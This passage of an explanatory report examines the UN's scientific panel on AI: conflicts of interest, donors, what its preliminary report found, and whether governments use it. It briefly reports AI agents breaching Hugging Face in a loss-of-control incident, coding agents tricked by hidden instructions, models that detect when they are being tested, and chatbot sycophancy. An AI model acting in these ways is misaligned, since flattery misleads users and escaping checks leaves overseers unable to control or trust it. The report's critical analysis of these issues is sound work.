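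Another UN body, the AI for Good Global Commission, includes company leaders who serve openly in that role. The ITU, a UN agency that helped screen the panel's applicants, set up the commission in the summer of 2026. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic among the other members. Because the commission is plainly not a disinterested scientific review, it has less need for strict rules on conflicts of interest.

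The commission has some links with the UN Panel. The ITU supplies two of the rapporteurs in the panel's secretariat, and Benioff's chief scientist is a panel member. These links don't show that the commission influences the panel, but they do mean that the ITU works closely with companies while also supporting an assessment of their products.

### Research that companies pay for

About two thirds of the members are mainly academics, and their ties to industry are much harder to see. A company can pay for a professor's doctoral students, provide free computing time or sponsor the professor's post. The UN's biographies rarely mention such support. One exception is Marivate's University of Pretoria chair, which is named after the South African bank Absa. According to Tech Policy Press, by July 2026 the panel had published no declarations that would show how many of the other academics have similar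 support.

Oweke writes that industry funds much AI research and that this favours commercial applications over work on the technology's effects on society. If he is right, excluding everyone with a company grant would rule out many qualified people, and the panel would still have to read the research those grants funded.

A panel of 40 people with no financial interests could weigh every study fairly and still produce a lopsided report. They would find many studies of how well AI writes computer code but few of what happens to a town when its call centre closes, and they are not allowed to do new research to fill the gaps.

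Companies also produce much of the evidence. The Umeå researchers writing in Tech Policy Press pointed out that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing the safety of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about capabilities. They objected that the panel didn't explain how it corrected for this. The panel probably had little choice about using the evidence, since few outsiders can test the most advanced models. But it could mark which findings rest on a company's own tests and which an independent group has repeated, which would help ministers more than knowing who funds a professor.

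The same researchers thought the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, a conflict of interest that does not involve company money. They did not question those members' integrity. A scientist who has spent ten years studying a danger is likely to think it important, and may be right. The resolution's reference to "professional" interests is broad enough to cover this, but almost every expert has such an interest, so disclosing it would add little to a list of publications.

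### The donors and their investments

The panel needs donors because the General Assembly created it without its own budget. When Guterres presented the 40 names, a South African reporter asked how an organisation running out of money would support them. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". Five months later, the preliminary report acknowledged money and help in kind from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

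Members are unpaid, so donors do not pay their salaries. Members also do not have to ask for money, because two people in the UN's digital office handle fundraising and logistics. Both arrangements help separate donors from the writing of the text.

All three donor governments have citizens on the panel, two in Germany's case, but this is weak grounds for suspicion because the members represent 37 nationalities. The Tech Policy Press critique makes a stronger point about the panel as a whole, which warns that a few rich countries and firms control AI while itself depending on three high-income governments and a private fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". The quoted phrase refers to the fortune of Pierre Omidyar, who founded the online marketplace eBay.

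The resolution calls for contributions to be "made public". The panel has named its donors, but it has not published how much each gave, what share was in kind or whether any conditions applied. Naming the donors may satisfy the wording, but the amounts matter most. The panel could easily manage without the Omidyar Network Fund if it paid 2 per cent of the costs, but if it paid 60 per cent, the staff would have good reason to worry about the fund's next decision.

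The evidence for a connection with AI companies is a notice that the Guardian attached to a series of articles. *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (BizPac Review, 2026) quotes the notice, which said the Omidyar Network had announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. BizPac Review is a partisan American site hostile to both the Guardian and Omidyar, but the quoted words are the Guardian's. The notice did not give the size of the holding. It also named the Omidyar Network, while the UN's list names the Omidyar Network Fund, so the legal entity that bought the shares may not be the one that supported the panel.

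The donor's shares could affect a finding only if the donor cared more about its investment than its charitable aims and managed to influence the staff or members. It is also unclear what an Anthropic shareholder would want the panel to write, since strict regulation could burden the company or burden its rivals more. An employee's interest is more direct, because the employee takes part in the drafting and knows what would please the employer.

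The Omidyar Network also funds some of the people who write about the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the call for more openness about donors, disclosed beneath the article that it had received a grant from the network, so readers can take that into account. The grant evidently didn't prevent the criticism.

In an investigation published by the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) claims that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The article names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, and according to its headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

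"Ties to funders" could describe a foundation that owns shares and supports the secretariat, or one that pays for a member's own research, and these would call for different responses. Acknowledging a conflict also doesn't mean admitting bias, since a tie can count as a conflict without having affected anyone's judgement. The Umeå researchers criticised the missing information in July, but wrote that it was "not evidence of capture". Still, a panel that had already published its members' declarations and its donors' contributions would have been much better placed to answer a newspaper's questions.

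### Registers, recusal and caps

A public register is the cheapest remedy. Each member would list employers, shareholdings above a set value, research grants and paid advice, and the panel would update the register every year. The European Medicines Agency's database suggests that this is workable for a body that judges companies' products. Some good candidates might not want to publish their finances to do unpaid work, so the register could give ranges instead of exact sums. It would add the most information about research funding, on which almost nothing is public now. It would add less about employment, which readers can mostly find in members' biographies, and nothing about donors' investments unless donors also had to declare them.

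A register only provides information, which someone then has to act on. The researchers writing in Tech Policy Press therefore proposed a standing committee with rules on recusal, and called for attention to balance within each team of authors.

The panel's first thematic brief shows how difficult it would be to write those rules. In September 2026, it assessed how AI agents breached the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A rule that excluded only employees of the company under review would have excluded nobody, because no member works for OpenAI.

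A broader rule would also cover the company's investors and competitors. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. Tadesse, Barral and Nickel would all have had to step aside. That would have been a considerable loss on such a technical subject, because they include the only two panel members who clearly do research at companies that train frontier models.

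Panel members with a conflict of interest could be allowed to answer questions and correct errors, but not to draft the findings or help decide on them. The panel would keep most of their expertise without having a competitor's employee write the findings. This works for a brief on one company but less well for the annual report, where a researcher from Meta has some interest in nearly every page about general-purpose models. For those chapters, publishing the drafters' names would be more practical than asking members to recuse themselves.

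Caps on industry members deal only with employment. The resolution's limit of two members per affiliation keeps one company from dominating, but it would have allowed Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce eight seats between them. A limit on the total number of company staff would prevent this. The present number, four of 40 members (10 per cent), seems modest, and a cap of five or six would not have excluded any of them.

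How industry employees are distributed across the panel's work may matter more than their share of the whole panel. The preliminary report covers seven areas, so an even split would put about six members on each. If all four employees of the large American firms worked on the chapter about AI science, they would be a majority of its authors but only a tenth of the panel. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* had already proposed limiting each working group to three experts with industry ties and having a separate council through which companies could give advice.

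Companies can also contribute without holding seats on the panel. Guterres welcomed the brief on the Hugging Face breach and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the panel. The resolution allows the panel to consult outsiders informally. A laboratory could explain its test results and answer members' questions, but leave the conclusions to them. The panel would need to publish whom it had consulted, or informal consultation would become the least visible way for companies to influence it.

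Donors need different rules from companies. The Umeå researchers want governments and the UN to pool contributions, so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. The panel would still depend on the pool's donors. Limiting each donor's share would reduce its dependence on any one of them, although with only four donors, at least one must be giving a quarter or more. The researchers also want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, because the UN's digital office, which coordinates the secretariat, has its own policy aims.

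Money from the UN's regular budget would compromise the panel's independence less than any donation, but the UN does not have that money. Until it does, the panel could, without a new resolution, publish the amounts and conditions of its donations and ask each private donor to declare its holdings in AI companies.

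## What the panels have produced and whether governments use it

A donor who influenced the UN Panel's findings would gain little if governments ignored them. By December 2026, the International AI Safety Report had appeared in one interim and two full editions, with short updates in between, and the UN Panel had published a preliminary report and one thematic brief. It is hard to find a decision that a government would have made differently without these publications.

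### What the mandates allow and exclude

The UN General Assembly gave its panel three ways to report its work: an annual summary report, thematic briefs on subjects the panel chooses, and up to two exchanges a year between the co-chairs and the Assembly. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, met the Assembly on 19 June 2026. At the launch of the panel's preliminary report, Bengio recalled that governments had asked many questions about the gap between countries that own advanced AI and those that don't, according to a UN transcript. The Assembly's resolution encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity. If an agency redesigned a training programme because of a finding, the panel's influence would be fairly easy to document.

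A thematic brief can serve as an early warning, although the resolution does not mention that purpose. The first brief dealt with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system that had the wrong goal, enough ability to reach it and too few barriers in its way. He said that all three conditions had now been met outside the laboratory.

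The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. The brief came out in an unedited version on 21 September, about ten weeks after the break-in, timed for the Assembly's high-level week. That was quick for a committee of 40, but the brief warned about what might follow an attack that had already happened, so no government could have used it to prevent that attack.

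Neither AI body can make or enforce rules, and neither may tell governments which policy to choose. The UN Panel has found it hard to avoid recommending policies. At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked for recommendations, and the co-chairs declined each time. Bengio wanted to keep scientific truth apart from people's preferences because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". Yet the Panel also writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer products. These are effectively policy recommendations. They may be good ones, but no study can show by itself which change is the most urgent.

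The panel excludes military AI, but the boundary is not always clear. It left out autonomous weapons and treats military misuse of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate. It does discuss whether AI could help private individuals develop biological weapons, but says it cannot determine the extent of that risk. Software that finds security flaws is harder to classify, because a criminal gang and an army could use the same program. In November, Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, but his scientific panel is not allowed to assess the evidence on them.

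### Why the panels cannot see inside the companies

Both AI bodies only review existing research. Outside researchers cannot study a model they don't have access to, so the research on an unreleased model is mostly what its developer has chosen to publish.

The UN Panel also has no legal means of getting more information. A General Assembly resolution can create a UN body, but it cannot make a private company open its records. Inspectors can enter nuclear plants because the states concerned have signed agreements allowing it, and no state has signed such an agreement for the UN Panel.

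Voluntary access would be of limited help. Suppose OpenAI let Inés Pereira, the invented statistician in Montevideo, test an unreleased model in Spanish if she kept the results confidential. She would learn something useful, but the panel could not cite her results, and readers could not check any claim based on them.

The gap matters most for the questions that worry the panel most. Some methods for detecting whether a model is being honest use its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that trusted outside evaluators can apply these methods to closed models only if developers give them deeper access. Bengio also told reporters that companies use unreleased versions of their models to write code for the next generation. If AI is speeding up its own development, the companies will probably know well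 before the panel does.

Ressa suggested giving independent evaluators and official statisticians access to usage data in a form that protects privacy. That would give the panel more published research to review without turning its members into inspectors.

### How quickly they report

The climate panel, the IPCC, usually takes six or seven years to complete a full round of reports. Three editions of the Safety Report came out in the 21 months to February 2026, and the UN Panel released its preliminary report four months after its first meeting. Ressa told the launch briefing that members had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May.

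An annual report can be fairly current about what AI models can do but well behind on how they affect people, because publishing quickly does not speed up the underlying research. Bengio pointed out that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, during which the systems keep improving. The panel's test scores ran to the spring of 2026, but its main American and Danish employment studies were from 2025 and described the effects of older systems.

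The haste also led to mistakes in the text. The summary of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter it summarises gives roughly 60 per cent, covers only the United States and makes the comparison with 1940. The main text also gives a forecast of 1.2 per cent a year as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote gives the same figure as total productivity growth. Neither mistake changes a major conclusion, but an official who relied on the summary could easily apply an American figure to the whole world. More rounds of outside review would probably have caught both mistakes.

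### What the preliminary report found

The report has a chapter for each of seven domains. The table gives one or two findings from each, with a question the panel could not settle.

| Domain | Finding | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months | Whether the trend will continue |
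| Science, health, education and agriculture | An AI system helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease | Whether tools that work in one place will work in another |
| Economy | AI raises productivity in well-defined tasks | Whether these gains will add up across an economy |
| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84 per cent of attempts | How much energy and water AI uses over its whole life cycle |
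| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded as well as true ones | How effects on individuals add up to effects on society |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People used sexualised deepfakes to manipulate images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries | How AI affects human autonomy over time |
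| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist | Whether they work |

Several chapters conclude that the same technology can help or harm depending on how people use it. An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye illustrates this. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, which suggests they had learned less than their practice scores indicated. The tutoring system reduced this harm.

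Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and machine translation into the language has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes uses unless someone has adapted and tested them for the local language and culture.

The panel found no sign that progress in AI capabilities was slowing. The best models answered about 95 per cent of questions correctly on one test of PhD-level science, up from 36 per cent in 2023. But the panel also gave reasons to distrust such scores. Models may have memorised published answers, many tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

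### How it deals with uncertainty

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. This list is one of the most useful parts of its report because funders can use it to see where more research is needed.

The UN Panel does not rate its confidence in individual findings, whereas IPCC authors use a standard vocabulary in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. When the UN Panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", readers cannot tell whether the members meant a remote possibility or an even chance. The members may have had no basis for a number, but they could still have rated the strength of the evidence.

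The panel treats economic forecasts better. At the low end, AI adds under 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60 per cent towards zero. The panel also explains that experts in one large survey disagreed mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less over how fast the technology would advance. At the launch, though, Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they have different pictures of where AI is going. He was answering a general question and the survey is only one source, but the panel's explanation would give governments a reason to study labour markets, while Bengio's would give them a reason to watch the technology.

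Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on", and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. If her description is right, the report probably understates what some members believe. She also implies that every member agreed, whereas the report's disclaimer refers only to a broad consensus.

### What the critics got right

The Umeå University researchers complained that the panel relied on developers for evidence about capabilities, and the report's box on cybersecurity supports this. The box describes how an Anthropic model called Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in a video program. It gives no reference for either claim, and the main source it cites on the model is Anthropic.

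The box also cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This is stronger evidence because Mozilla's own engineers had to confirm and repair the flaws. The panel could have explained this difference.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023, and the EU's AI Act kept a reference to systems being "designed". The UN Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of designers or objectives. Salvaggio thinks policies based on this definition will overlook the people responsible. For instance, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering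 users. In his view, companies strengthened that habit through training and then released the product.

Salvaggio is right about the definition and about some of the wording. The September press release has the same weakness, stating that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" in the Hugging Face incident without saying who overlooked them. But the report assigns responsibility elsewhere. It says that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and that AI's persuasiveness depends on developers' choices. One chapter also devotes a whole section to problems with testing, although Salvaggio claims it relies on benchmarks without discussing their limits. His narrower point, that passing an exam is different from doing a job, is still valid.

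McNeil (2026) raises a different objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. The panel warns that a few companies hold too much power but also wants more countries to adopt AI, which would bring those companies more customers. A country could build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The panel mentions a global fund as a possible source of help, but the fund could deepen that dependence if large technology companies supplied much of the money or equipment.

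The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. The Assembly did not allow the panel to recommend reforms, as its co-chairs said at the launch. McNeil's article, published three weeks later, criticizes the panel for not recommending any that would redistribute control. He argues more convincingly that deciding what counts as an opportunity is already a political choice. The panel could respond by comparing the long-term costs of different ways to adopt AI, including the cost of switching suppliers, without telling governments which to choose.

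### Who has used the Safety Report

Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* quotes Bengio's hope that the second edition would give decision-makers "the rigorous evidence needed" to make AI safe and beneficial. That describes the report's aim. Evidence of an effect would be a law or strategy that cites the report and, ideally, a sign that its drafters changed something because of the report.

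The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim edition appeared, so the Act cannot have drawn much on it.

Governments had commissioned the first full edition of the Safety Report to inform the Paris summit of February 2025, so it is more surprising that the summit's final statement did not mention the report. The statement praised the earlier meetings at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and mentioned the UN Panel, which had not yet been created. Neither the United States nor Britain, the report's host, signed the statement.

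The evidence of influence is better in California. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published a report on frontier AI policy that cited the Safety Report in its discussion of risks. That September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The legislature's findings refer to the expert group. The Safety Report may therefore have influenced the law indirectly, but the experts cited many other works, and California legislators had already passed a stricter AI bill in 2024, which Newsom vetoed.

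The report's influence is also hard to separate from its chair's. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. If an idea appears in both the code and the Safety Report, he may have brought it to the code himself.

The UN Panel cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments that wait for good evidence about AI may find it is too late to act. This idea features prominently in the summary that the UN sent to every government. Such citations help a finding reach more countries, but they also mean that agreement between the two bodies is not fully independent confirmation.

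Press coverage and academic commentary show that people noticed a report, but not that any ministry changed its plans. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), for example, appeared five days after the panel's preliminary report. Such quick attention from a Chinese university is encouraging because the panel wants readers in every region.

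### From Geneva to Barbados

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. The UN General Assembly's resolution provided for a presentation of the panel's report, thematic discussions and a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs. Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the resolution did not give the Dialogue that role or a mandate to make governments respond to the findings.

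The summary is weak evidence of influence even if it repeats the panel's conclusions, because the co-chairs draft it and governments do not have to adopt it. The European Union's statement supporting the panel's independence is also weak evidence, since a government can support an institution without acting on its findings.

The Dialogue can also influence the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Such tasks could make its work more relevant, but they could also leave its 40 unpaid members less time for subjects that governments would prefer to avoid.

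The next important meeting was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX quotes a more modest appeal for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the separate Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of access to markets.

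WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that Guterres wanted comparable assessments, common terminology and lessons from serious incidents. The panel had raised a similar concern in July, when it reported that countries had no comparable standards for evaluation. He may well have been drawing on its work, but the similarity is weak evidence of that, because leading developers had been issuing their own warnings and recent cyberattacks had also shown the need for such measures.

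In one case, Guterres may have influenced the panel. He proposed a global fund for AI capacity, and the panel then mentioned his proposal in its report as something that might help. Someone who found the fund in both the report and a UN decision could wrongly conclude that the panel's scientists had thought of it.

### What climate and ozone can show

Supporters of scientific panels often point to environmental treaties. Oweke argues that climate change and biodiversity show how balancing scientific credibility and political legitimacy well can spur collective action. The timing of the climate treaty seems to support this argument. The IPCC adopted its first assessment in August 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992. The convention names the IPCC as a source of scientific advice.

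However, governments were already considering a treaty before they had the assessment. In December 1988, when the Assembly endorsed the new panel, it also asked for advice on what a possible climate convention might contain. The panel was therefore partly a result of existing political will. The finished convention set no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States opposed them, although its negotiators had the same assessment as everyone else.

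At the launch of the preliminary report, a reporter from AFP suggested that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that the UN now had the Global Dialogue for policy, and that scientists could still campaign as individuals. This division of labour keeps politics out of the assessment, but it makes the panel dependent on a Dialogue with few powers of its own.

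There is stronger evidence that the ozone assessments influenced governments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. It also required governments to review its limits beginning in 1990, and at least every four years after that, using assessments by expert panels. The first panels reported in 1989. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

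Even here, other causes contributed. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and a separate NASA-led review had strengthened the evidence in 1988. That year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them, and substitutes were being developed. Because stricter limits were becoming cheaper while the science became clearer, it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed.

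Measuring a panel's effect requires knowing what governments would have done without it. We can't observe what they would have done in the 1990s without the IPCC, and comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because those that pay attention to assessments are probably the ones that already wanted to act. The best evidence would come from records of individual decisions, such as a draft law that changed after officials read a finding, or a negotiator's notes on why a delegation conceded.

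The ozone panels' assessments fed into scheduled treaty decisions about specific limits, so governments had a reason to read them and a date by which to act. The AI panels have no comparable treaty to inform. If states agreed on the framework Guterres wants, they could give the UN Panel a similar role by requiring a regular review of safety standards in light of its reports.

### The 2027 review

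The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has promised its "first comprehensive report" for 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue that May. That Dialogue matters more than the first because governments will hold talks on AI governance priorities alongside it. If the text they agree on included a finding from the panel's report that governments had not raised before, that would be the clearest sign of influence so far.

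The result of the talks will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, states "may" then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution does not end the panel automatically or guarantee its renewal, so states could extend it as it is, change its terms or close it.

The vote is hard to predict. Only two states opposed the panel's members in February 2026, and many of the 57 that voted against Russia's draft in November did so on procedural grounds. Guterres, who championed the panel, will have left office by then, and his proposed deadline for a risk framework falls midway through the same session.

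Governments will need evidence of whether the panel has been useful, but nobody appears to be collecting it systematically so far. The secretariat could ask each ministry which findings it had used, for which decisions, and what it had needed but could not find. The answers would be partial because officials like to appear well informed, but if a ministry named a specific regulation or purchase, others could check its answer.

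The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. The current members' terms run until February 2029, so the panel would still have its 40 experts, but states could disagree about whether it still had a mandate.
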